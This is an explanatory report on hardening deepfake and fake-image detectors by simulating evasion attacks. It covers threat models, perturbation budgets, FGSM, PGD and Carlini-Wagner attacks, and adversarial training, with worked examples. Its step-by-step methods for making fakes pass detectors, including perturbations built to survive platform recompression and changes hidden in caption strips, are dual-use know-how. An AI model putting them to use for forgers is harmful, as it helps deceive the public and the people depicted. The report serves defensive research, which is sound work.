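# Hardening deepfake and fake-image detectors by simulating evasion attacks

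## What a fake-image detector does and what it means to evade one

A fake-image detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that a generative model made or altered an image. Social media platforms, newsrooms and government bodies run such programs, usually without disclosing how they work. People do poorly at the task unaided. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. Random guessing would give 50%.

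Most detectors are neural networks that learn from examples to tell real images from fake ones. An attacker can change a detector's answer from fake to real by altering the image too slightly for people to see. Researchers now make such alterations themselves to find out what a detector relies on and to train it to withstand them.

### Altered faces and wholly generated images

Some fakes change part of a real picture. In others a generator produces every pixel. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, divide face deepfakes into four types:

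- Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's body.
- Face reenactment transfers someone's movements or expressions onto another face.
- Face editing changes an attribute such as age or expression.
- Entire face synthesis invents a person who does not exist.

The first three leave much of the original photograph in place, so a detector has to find traces of manipulation and blending in a mostly genuine image.

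Two kinds of generator produce most of the whole-image fakes in this literature. A generative adversarial network (GAN), such as ProGAN or StyleGAN, trains two networks against each other, a generator and a classifier that learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney do this on a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder then expands to full size.

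### Scores, thresholds and errors

Formally, a detector is a function f that turns an image x into a number f(x), where a higher number means "more likely fake". Whoever runs it picks a threshold, and the system flags every image that scores above it. Take ten images with invented scores:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five real photographs | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Five fakes | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
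| The same five fakes after an attack | 0.15, 0.08, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 |

With the threshold at 0.5 and no attack, the detector catches four of the five fakes, so its true positive rate is 80%. It also flags one of the five real photographs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lets a second fake through.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots one rate against the other as the threshold changes, and the AUC equals the chance that a random fake scores above a random real image. In the example, the fake scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs of one fake and one real image, so the AUC is 0.88. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

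After the attack, the fake scores higher than the photograph in only 3 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.12. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the detector now usually ranks fakes as more genuine than photographs. Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unattacked images, was 80%. Robust accuracy, the same share on attacked images, is zero, and the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the detector misjudges, is 100%. One of the five fakes had already passed as genuine before the attack, with a score of 0.30, so an attack success rate needs to be compared with the error rate before the attack.

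AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but a deployed system needs one. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) tested one detector on fakes that human judges had taken for real. The detector ranked fakes above real images fairly well, with an AUC of 0.788, but its accuracy was only 57% because the threshold of 0.5 was in the wrong place.

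False positives deserve more weight than they usually get. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploaded pictures are fake, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine photographs, so more than four in five of the pictures it flags are genuine. In a recent case of such an error, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in October 2026 that Google's SynthID detector had marked five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, though the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. SynthID looks for a watermark and is not a trained real-or-fake classifier, but a false positive from either does the same harm to the person accused.

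### Four families of detector

Older methods looked for visible mistakes, such as impossible reflections in the eyes, so they help only with images of certain subjects. The detectors relevant to this report use subtler cues and fall into four broad groups.

**Networks trained on pixels.** Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on 720,000 images, half real and half from ProGAN. They randomly blurred and JPEG-compressed many of the images during training. They tested the network on ten other generators and measured average precision, another ranking score that needs no threshold (1 is perfect, and chance is 0.5 here). It scored 0.985 on StyleGAN and 0.882 on BigGAN. It scored only 0.663 on face swaps, while a version trained without the blur and compression scored 0.982.

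In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) ran the ProGAN-trained detector on images from newer text-to-image and diffusion generators. It caught between 3% and 5% of the fakes while correctly labeling more than 99% of the real images as real. They argue that the network had learned to detect GAN fingerprints and labeled everything without one as real.

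Frequency detectors treat an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry large areas of colour to fine ones that carry edges and texture. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues found grid-like patterns in this representation for every GAN they examined. They traced the patterns to upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small grid of values and fills in the gaps. When separating real faces from StyleGAN faces, a linear classifier was right 75.78% of the time using pixels and 100% of the time using frequencies. However, Ojha and colleagues saw no such repeated pattern in the average frequency spectra of the diffusion images they checked.

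**A simple classifier on CLIP features.** CLIP is a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match pictures with descriptions. Ojha and colleagues left it unchanged and trained a single linear layer on the 768 numbers it produces for each image. The training fakes again came only from ProGAN. On generators outside the training set, this detector, now usually called UnivFD, was about 23 percentage points more accurate than the pixel-trained network, probably because its features had not been fitted to one generator's flaws.

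**Reconstruction detectors.** These use the generator itself as a measuring instrument. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, pass an image x through the autoencoder of a diffusion model, which compresses it with an encoder E and rebuilds it with a decoder D. They then measure the distance

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x))).

The autoencoder rebuilds images from its own generator almost exactly and real photographs less well, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. When there are several candidate generators, the method uses the smallest error from their autoencoders. It needs no training, and it reached a mean average precision of 0.992 across seven generators, including versions of Midjourney whose autoencoder is not public. An earlier method, DIRE, runs the full diffusion process to rebuild the image and trains a network on the differences between the original and the rebuilt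 version.

Some methods combine these families. DRCT, a training method that recurs in the attack literature, uses Stable Diffusion to reconstruct real photographs and trains a pixel or CLIP detector to tell the reconstructions from the originals.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered on purpose so that the detector misjudges it while a person sees little or no change. The attacker looks for a version x′ of the image x that makes the detector's error as large as possible, subject to a limit:

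‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the perturbation budget. Each pixel of an ordinary image has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A budget of 8/255, which Mavali and colleagues use, lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 150,528 values in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels.

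The budget is a rough measure of how visible a change is. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, acknowledge that such measures do not always match what people perceive. Changing 1% of the pixels by one step, 1/255, was enough to make the detector of Wang and colleagues classify half of the fakes as real. To get half of the real photographs flagged as fake, they had to alter just under 7% of the pixels.

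What the attacker knows about the detector matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can compute its gradients, which show how to shift each pixel value to lower the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights, but can send the detector many images and learn from its verdicts or scores, or build the attack on a surrogate, a substitute model that does the same job. An adversarial example built on one detector often fools another, which is called transfer. Carlini and Farid trained their own surrogate, which was weaker than the target detector, and the images that fooled it cut the target's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22.

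Reconstruction detectors can be attacked through their autoencoder, even though they contain no trained classifier. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, altered fakes so that the autoencoder rebuilt them badly. At perturbation budgets of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUC of three such detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below. The white-box and black-box labels are hard to apply here, because anyone who makes a fake with an open generator already has the matching autoencoder.

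Published AUCs under attack are not always comparable. Demchenko and colleagues alter only the fakes, as a forger would, while Mavali and colleagues also alter the real images. Altering both moves the real and fake scores in opposite directions, past each other, and makes the drop in AUC look larger.

Degradation is the ordinary loss of image quality from JPEG compression, resizing or blur. Unlike an adversarial example, it involves no intent to deceive. A platform that recompresses an uploaded adversarial example may damage the perturbation along with the picture. Degradation alone can also make a detector miss fakes, and Carlini and Farid note that routine resizing, cropping or recompression often lowers the true positive rate by more than ten percentage points.

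### Why someone is always on the other side

People who make harmful fake images want them to go undetected, which is why Carlini and Farid call fake-image detection "inherently adversarial". Most image recognition doesn't face this problem, though filters for banned content do. For example, a program that sorts photographs of dogs from photographs of cats makes errors because of bad lighting and odd angles, which don't change in response to improvements in the program.

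One example is Andrew Walz, a supposed candidate for Congress from Rhode Island with a verified Twitter account. A 17-year-old had invented him and taken his portrait from a website of faces generated by StyleGAN. The detector of Wang and colleagues rated the portrait 87% likely to be fake. After an invisible perturbation, it rated the same portrait 99% likely to be real.

The forger can also try many images. Any convincing portrait would have worked for Mr. Walz, so a forger facing a detector that catches 90% of fakes needs about ten uploads on average to get one through. Timing also favors the forger. A defender who can study the forger's methods for months may well find the old fakes, but by then a post on a social network has long since had its effect.

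Detectors are also more fragile than ordinary classifiers. Carlini and Farid found that the perturbations needed to fool a detector were 10 to 16 times smaller than those needed to fool the same kind of network trained on everyday objects. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one network design to tell real images from generated ones and, separately, dogs from cats. With the same limit on perturbation size, an attack moved the network's internal features further in the fake-detection task. This is roughly what one would expect, because the traces a generator leaves are themselves small changes to the pixels, whereas the differences between dogs and cats survive such changes.

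### Attacking one's own detector

Developers can harden a detector by attacking it before forgers do. They decide what knowledge and budget the simulated attacker has, then build adversarial examples against their own system. Studying which images evaded detection and what the perturbations changed can reveal that the detector relied on an accidental feature of its training data. The developers then use adversarial training, in which they train the detector on the attacked images with their true labels so that it learns to classify perturbed fakes as fake. Finally, they attack the detector again. Repeating the old attack proves little, because the detector has just trained on it, so a serious test requires an adaptive attack, designed against the hardened detector with full knowledge of the defence.

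At each round the developers have to check clean accuracy as well as robust accuracy, because a detector that resists attacks but misjudges ordinary photographs is not useful. It was unclear from the start whether adversarial training would work well for fake detection, since it gives only limited robustness on ordinary image classification. Carlini and Farid consider fake detection the harder problem and suspected that adversarial training might not achieve much by itself.

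## Choosing which attacker to simulate

Developers who attack their own detector first have to choose a threat model, which is a description of the attacker they are imitating. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) builds a threat model from four questions: what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, what they may do to the input, and whether they act before or after the defender. What happens to a fake image on its way to the detector also matters, because platforms shrink and recompress uploads.

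A detector hardened against one kind of attacker may have no protection against another, so the choice of attacker to simulate limits the conclusions that later results can support. Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers on defending classifiers against small perturbations and found that few described a real system that an attacker restricted to such perturbations would threaten.

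### Passing a fake or discrediting a photograph

Most researchers simulate a forger who wants a fake to pass as real. The opposite attacker alters a copy of a genuine photograph, for example of police violence, so that detectors flag it. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, note that organisations documenting abuses want detection tools partly so that nobody can dismiss real evidence as fake.

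The second attacker, who wants real photographs flagged as fake, is also worth simulating, because this attack can be the more effective one. When Mavali and colleagues attacked HIVE, a commercial detector, at a budget of 8/255, its accuracy on real photographs fell from 99% to 52%, while its accuracy on fakes fell only from 96% to 84%, possibly because HIVE treats unfamiliar noise as a sign of generation. Carlini and Farid found the reverse, having to change about seven times as many pixels to get photographs flagged as to get fakes through. The HIVE result is weak evidence about which direction is harder in general, since Mavali and colleagues tested only about 200 images and built the perturbations on other detectors.

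The discrediting attacker is limited because the detector still gives the original file the same score, so the attack works best when the altered copy is the one in circulation.

### How much the attacker knows

Whoever runs a detector partly chooses its attackers. Leibowicz and colleagues list five levels of exposure:

- Anyone can download the trained detector.
- Anyone can send it as many images as they like.
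- The design is public, but the weights are not.
- Only approved users can query it, perhaps a fixed number of times.
- One organisation uses it privately and doesn't reveal that it exists.

A private detector still leaks information if the platform acts on its verdicts. If the platform immediately removes or labels a picture, the uploader learns that the detector flagged it. They learn much less from a delayed response that doesn't identify the picture.

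The form of the detector's answer also matters, because a numerical score lets an attacker see whether a tiny change helped, while a yes or no reveals only whether the picture crossed the threshold. *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person with no forensic training who sees only yes or no and doesn't know which detector is answering. The person collects tips from forums and photography sites and has a language model turn them into editing scripts that run on an ordinary computer. Every detector tested was vulnerable to some of these edits, but an edit that worked well on one detector often did little to another.

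Researchers disagree over whether to simulate an attacker who has the detector's weights. Serrano and colleagues call white-box attacks largely unrealistic, because attackers can rarely see the internals of deployed detectors, and they consider attacks that need many queries often infeasible. They therefore study attackers who build an image using a surrogate model and submit it once. Carlini and Farid argue, in effect, that secrecy is a poor defence. Even their black-box attacker knows that a detector is running and roughly how it works.

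It seems reasonable to us to test attackers with and without access to the detector, provided that the results are kept separate. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, a benchmark of ready-made adversarial images, state the attacker's access for every experiment. They also point out that a detector that fails against adversarial images made using other detectors is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against an attack built specifically for it. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which proposes a new detector, does not test white-box or adaptive attacks and limits its robustness claims accordingly.

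Reconstruction detectors fit this scheme badly, for the reasons given in the previous section. According to Demchenko and colleagues, the main thing a forger may not know is which autoencoders the defender compares images against. If the forger's own autoencoder is missing from that set, the fake may pass without any perturbation.

### Four names for a mismatched attacker

"Black-box" covers everything from a near-copy of the target to a guess. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, ran into this when they tried to test commercial services and had no idea what data to train their surrogate on. Their DUMB scheme compares surrogate and target on three points: dataset source, model architecture, and balance, meaning the proportion of each class in the training data. This gives eight cases, C1 to C8. Serrano and colleagues apply the scheme to deepfake detectors and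 keep the balance equal, which leaves four:

| Case | Architecture | Training data | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | A platform runs a published detector, and the forger downloads it |
| C3 | Different | Same | Both use a standard public dataset, but the platform picks a smaller network to save computing |
| C5 | Same | Different | Both use the best-known network, but the platform trains it on its own collection |
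| C7 | Different | Different | The platform builds its own detector on private data |

Both groups treat C1 as the white-box case. Outside C1, attackers don't know which case they are in, so a developer who tests only one of the four cases is assuming that someone knows which case applies, when nobody does.

The case names are too coarse to fit every attacker. Carlini and Farid's surrogate falls somewhere between C3 and C7 because it was a smaller network than the target and was trained on a separate set of images from the same generator. Serrano and colleagues use C5 and C7 more loosely than the original scheme does. They trained all their surrogates and targets on one dataset and took only the attacked images from another, so their C7 attacker knows more about the target than the name suggests. The scheme also leaves out the attacker's goal, budget and number of queries, so these need to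 be stated alongside the case name.

### How large a change to allow

A budget is easier to interpret after converting it into peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely one image matches another. It uses the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to the colour values:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means the two images are closer. If no pixel value changes by more than k steps, the MSE can't exceed k², so the PSNR is at least 20 · log₁₀(255 / k). That minimum is about 30.1 dB for k = 8 and 48.1 dB for k = 1.

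| Budget | Lowest possible PSNR | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 48.1 dB | Carlini and Farid |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | Mavali and colleagues; Eddoubi and colleagues |
| 9/255 | 29.0 dB | Serrano and colleagues |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| 32/255 | 18.0 dB | Eddoubi and colleagues |

An image reaches the lowest decibel value only if every colour value changes by the full amount, and real attacks usually leave it a few decibels higher. Carlini and Farid chose 1/255 because ordinary image files store colour values in whole steps, so saving the picture rounds smaller changes away.

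The guarantee concerns average error, not what people see. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would notice, but many colour values change by large amounts, so the shifted picture falls outside any small budget. Serrano and colleagues chose 9/255 by looking at examples. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call their perturbations imperceptible and describe those at 16/255 and 32/255 as bounded worst cases. We would be wary of any paper that calls changes at 16/255 invisible.

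### What happens to the image after the attack

Some developers test the attacked file exactly as the attacker saved it. Eddoubi and colleagues do this and call it the worst case. This setting is right for a detector that scans the original upload, but it is not always the worst case, because compression can reduce the detector's accuracy as well as weaken the perturbation.

A fact-checker usually sees a picture after a platform has processed it. Mavali and colleagues simulate this processing at two strengths. The medium setting shrinks the image to 75% of its size and applies JPEG compression at quality 50. The high setting blurs the image, halves its size, compresses it at quality 20 and adds noise. Most of their attacks were weaker after this processing but still impaired detection.

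A more careful attacker plans for the processing. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that works on average over many transformations t, such as resizing, re-encoding and taking a screenshot:

min over δ of the average of ℓ(f(t(x + δ)), real),

where ℓ measures how far the detector's answer is from "real". This attacker also changes only strips at the top or bottom of the picture, where people often put meme captions. The changes can therefore be visible without looking suspicious.

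### Forgers who don't need invisible changes

Carlini and Farid doubt that a real forger would keep to a perturbation budget. Resizing a fake or swapping it for another is easier than computing gradients and is sometimes enough to evade detection.

The average of ten uploads to get past a detector that catches 90% of fakes assumes that each new fake has an independent 10% chance of getting through. The first success then comes on upload n with probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.1, and the average value of n is 1/0.1 = 10. More than half of such forgers would succeed within seven uploads, and 90% within 22. If the detector catches 99% of fakes, the average rises to 100. Leibowicz and colleagues make the same calculation for a detector that is 99.9% accurate and get 1,000.

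These averages depend heavily on the tries being independent. Slight variations of one picture tend to get similar scores, and a detector may catch nearly everything from one generator and almost nothing from another. Platforms can also lock accounts after repeated failures. We would treat ten tries as a rough guide to how little protection a 90% detection rate gives, not as a forecast.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers needed their altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for example, crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Forgers' needs vary. A fake profile picture only has to look like a real photograph of somebody. A fake sexual image meant to humiliate a particular woman has to be recognisable as her, but the forger can crop it,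 recolour it or generate another one.

Carlini and Farid argue that tiny perturbations are worth studying because they are the hard case for an attacker. An attacker with more freedom can also make small changes, so a detector that fails against small changes also fails against less restricted attackers.

We find this convincing as a reason to attack detectors, but it doesn't apply to defending them. A detector that resists every change up to 8/255 may still fail against a crop or a caption. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attempts to break it within its perturbation budget. When they let the attacker change any background pixels as long as the digit stayed readable, accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, typically within six tries.

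Hardening a detector can help a forger who keeps uploading ordinary fakes until one gets through. Suppose a detector catches 90% of ordinary fakes and no perturbed ones, and hardening changes those rates to 80% and 50%. The forger uploading ordinary fakes now needs five uploads on average instead of ten, while a forger who can compute perturbations needs two instead of one. The hardened detector catches more fakes overall only if more than one in six are perturbed.

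Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence which raises error on ordinary inputs should count as making a system less secure. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, dissents in the paper. He argues that it also matters how easily and repeatably an attacker can find an error, and that developers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks. We lean towards Goodfellow's view for fake detection because the small-perturbation attack is unusually convenient. Carlini and Farid's version took under a tenth of a second per image and worked on nearly every fake.

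Hardening can therefore make a quick and nearly certain method of evasion fail more often, within the budget and access that the developers tested. For people harmed by fakes, this matters most when the forger needs one particular picture to pass. Hardening can't guarantee that the detector will catch that picture after a visible edit, or that it will catch a different fake of the same person.

### Who moves first

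Carlini and Farid add that whoever acts second has the advantage. When a forger can study a platform's deployed detector, the forger needs one successful attack, while the platform has to stop all of them. When a fact-checking organisation scans old news photographs, the forgers can no longer change their work, and the defender can adapt. They expect forgers to win on social media anyway, because the half-life of a tweet is "on the order of minutes" and the contest ends within hours.

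Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, measured this by repeatedly recording the view counts of about 5,000 tweets. The median tweet got half of its first day's views within about 80 minutes, which is somewhat slower than Carlini and Farid suggest but supports their point about the first few hours. However, successful fakes may spread differently from the median tweet, which had only seven views after half an hour in a companion sample. The study also does not account for posts that go viral days or months later, so a detector that catches up after a day may still be useful against the fakes that spread longest.

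Over longer periods, the forger is at a disadvantage because they cannot change a picture that others have already copied. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in a related setting. Tools such as Fawkes let people perturb their own photographs before posting them, so that face-recognition systems trained on the photographs would fail to identify them. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and a face-recognition model released in March 2021 defeated it. A perturbed fake similarly has to fool every later detector that anyone runs on it. At the moment of upload, however, the forger acts after the detector has been built, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that this kind of evasion favours the attacker.

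Which attacker a developer should simulate depends on how the detector will be used. For searching an archive, it makes sense to train on perturbations that forgers have already used. For an upload filter, the simulated attacker has to target the finished detector.

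## Simulating an attacker who has the detector

Developers can most easily simulate an attacker who has a full copy of the detector, because they already have the detector themselves. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes two ways to measure how robust a network is. Researchers can try to prove that no change to the input below a certain size will fool it, which is hard and in practice has required approximations. Or they can attack the network and see how small a change succeeds. An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, so a weak attack makes the network look far more robust than it is.

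White-box attacks rely on the same calculations used in training. During training, a developer feeds in images and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the detector's answers are. The backpropagation algorithm then computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and the developer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, uses backpropagation to compute how the loss would change if each pixel value moved slightly, and adjusts the image to increase the loss. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel value at once.

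### A detector small enough to work by hand

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Imagine a toy detector that multiplies each value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b:

z(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The total z is the logit. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into the probability that the picture is fake, so a logit of 0 means 50%, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Suppose the weights have an average size m of 0.002, some positive and some negative, and a fake picture has a logit of +1, so the detector flags it.

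To lower the logit, the attacker moves each value against its weight: down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. With a budget ε of 1/255, one value lowers the logit by only about 0.002/255, or eight millionths. But all 150,528 values push the same way:

drop in logit = ε · m · n = (1/255) × 0.002 × 150,528 ≈ 1.18.

The logit falls from +1 to −0.18, and the probability of "fake" falls from 73% to 45%. At a threshold of 0.5 the fake passes as real, although no value has changed by more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. With changes of up to 8/255, the logit would drop by 9.4 and the probability of "fake" would be about 0.02%.

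Random noise of the same size barely moves the logit. If each value goes up or down by one step with equal chance, the contributions mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the logit typically moves by about 0.003, 388 times less than under the attack (388 is the square root of 150,528).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that small changes can fool a classifier because their effects add up. Even if the limit on the change to each pixel value stays the same, the combined effect grows with the number of values in the picture. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on handwritten digits with random noise added still misclassified at least 86% of the attacked digits. A developer who tests a detector only against random noise therefore learns very little about how it handles attacks.

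Real detectors are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that modern networks are close enough to linear over short distances for the same addition to work. They attribute this to designers choosing nearly linear components, which make training easier.

### One step in the direction of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, applies the toy attack to any network:

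x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

L is the loss, y is the true label ("fake" for a forger's picture), and ∇ₓL is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full budget in whichever direction makes the detector more wrong. Discarding the sizes makes sense because the budget limits each value separately. An attacker who wants a real photograph flagged uses the same formula with "real" as the true label.

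For the toy detector, FGSM finds the best attack within the budget. For a deep network, it makes a guess from the slope at the starting point, which may change a short distance away. In *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, Gandhi and Jain (2020) tried FGSM on two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which they had trained on 5,000 celebrity photographs and 5,000 face swaps. Before the attack, both networks detected more than 95% of the fakes. With ε at 0.02, about 5/255, VGG-16 detected none and ResNet-18 detected 7.5%.

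The remaining 7.5% is there because one step was too crude for some pictures, not because ResNet-18 resists attack on them, since a slower attack by the same researchers brought ResNet-18 to zero as well.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the sign step and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. For example, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a red value of 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the gradient keeps pointing up, and projection then holds it at 128. If changes elsewhere in the picture alter what the network responds to and the gradient reverses when the value is at 124, the value goes back down. FGSM is the special case of one step of size ε.

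The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget. For example, Demchenko and colleagues use 20 steps of ε/10. These add up to 2ε, so a value can reach any point in its permitted range wherever it started.

Gradient methods can get stuck at a point that no small change improves, even though a better point exists further away. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. This is why PGD became the default attack for testing and for adversarial training. The evidence comes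 only from handwritten digits and small pictures of everyday objects, and they acknowledge that their search could have missed an isolated point that gives a much better attack.

PGD can attack any quantity whose gradient the attacker can compute, so it doesn't need a trained classifier. To attack detectors that measure reconstruction error, Demchenko and colleagues ran PGD on the autoencoder in two ways. One version pushes the encoder's compressed version of the altered picture as far as possible from that of the original. The other directly increases the visual difference between the altered picture and its reconstruction, as measured by LPIPS, a score that compares images using a neural network's features. The second version defeated the detectors more effectively but damaged the picture more visibly. At a budget of 3/255, the LPIPS distance between the original and the attacked picture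 was about 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the first version.

### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and make the detector as wrong as possible within it. The attack of Carlini and Wagner fixes the outcome and minimises the change δ. In the version that measures the change by its Euclidean length, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ).

The first term is the sum of the squared changes. The function g is positive while the detector is right and zero or negative once the detector is fooled. The constant c sets the weight of fooling the detector relative to keeping the change small. For a detector with a single output, Carlini and Farid use the detector's score as g.

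Suppose every weight in the toy detector has a size of exactly 0.002, and let g be the logit. The minimum is at δᵢ = −c·wᵢ/2, so each value again moves against its weight, and the logit drops by about 0.30c. With c = 1, the logit only falls from +1 to +0.70 and the attack fails. With c = 10, it falls to −2, but the change is three times as large as necessary.

The attacker finds the smallest c that works by binary search. Carlini and Farid start with the range from 0 to 100 and repeatedly try the midpoint, keeping the lower half if the attack succeeds and the upper half if it fails. For the toy detector, the search would succeed at 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, then fail at 3.125, where the logit is still +0.06. It would settle near 3.32, where each pixel value moves by about 0.85/255.

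The full attack has three further parts:

- **Valid pixels.** The attacker writes the altered picture as x′ = ½(tanh(ω) + 1) and searches over ω. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value stays between 0 and 1 without any clipping.
- **A margin.** Carlini and Wagner define g as max(Z₁ − Z₂, −κ), where Z₁ is the logit of the answer to avoid and Z₂ that of the answer the attacker wants. With κ = 0 the attack stops as soon as the detector changes its answer. A larger κ pushes the picture further past the threshold, which makes it more likely to fool other networks too.
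- **Logits instead of probabilities.** A detector that is almost certain barely changes its probability when the picture changes slightly. If g used the probability, c would have to be huge to get the attack moving and would then be far too large near the threshold. Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of g. The worst was the loss that most networks train on, and it needed changes about three times larger than the best.

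Carlini and Wagner developed their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image, which showed that the defence had stopped the older attacks without removing the adversarial examples they searched for.

The attack is slow. Gandhi and Jain needed about two minutes per picture, but it reduced both of their networks to 0% on fakes.

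Rounding when the attacker saves the file can also undo the attack. Suppose the toy detector gives a fake a logit of +0.5. The smallest successful change moves each value by 0.42 of a step, so rounding restores every original value. The attacker can instead move 43% of the values by one whole step each and leave the rest unchanged. Carlini and Wagner repair rounding errors by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and Carlini and Farid redesigned their attack around whole steps.

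The attacker also needs to know the detector's threshold. The toy picture at 45% passes if the threshold is 50%, but a cautious platform might flag everything above 30%. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, build this into the attack by lowering

m(x) = logit(p(x)) − logit(τ),

where p is the detector's probability, τ is its threshold, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) turns a probability back into a logit. With τ = 0.3, the toy picture's m starts at 1.85 instead of 1. A change of 1/255 per value is no longer enough, and the attacker needs 2/255. Mamede and colleagues also use a Carlini-Wagner objective inside a fixed budget of 8/255, so the two approaches can be combined.

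### Carlini and Farid's five attacks

Carlini and Farid were among the first to use these methods against fake-image detectors. They mainly attacked the ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues had trained on ProGAN images. They tried five attacks, using 10,000 fakes from the images released with that detector, each 224 × 224 pixels.

They first minimised the Euclidean length of the change, with the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs. A length of 0.02 got half of the fakes past the detector, and at 0.1 it caught only 0.1% of them. Spread evenly over the picture, a length of 0.02 changes each value by about one seventy-fifth of a step. Fooling the toy detector would take a length of about 1.3, so its invented weights make it look far sturdier than a real one.

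Carlini and Farid then limited each change to 1/255, which amounts to flipping the lowest bit of a stored value, so that the changes would survive saving. They also looked for the fewest pixels they needed to change. After each round they restored the pixels that had changed least, barred them from further change and ran the attack again. Changing 2% of the pixels, about 1,000 of the 50,176 in each picture, fooled the detector on 71.3% of the fakes. Changing 4% fooled it on 89.7%, and changing less than 11% was enough for nearly every fake.

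They repeated the attack on the frequency-based detector of Frank and colleagues. That detector also identifies which generator made an image, so they counted an attack as successful only if the detector classified the image as real, not if it chose the wrong generator. Flipping the lowest bit of half of the pixels cut its detection rate on ProGAN images from 99% to 0%.

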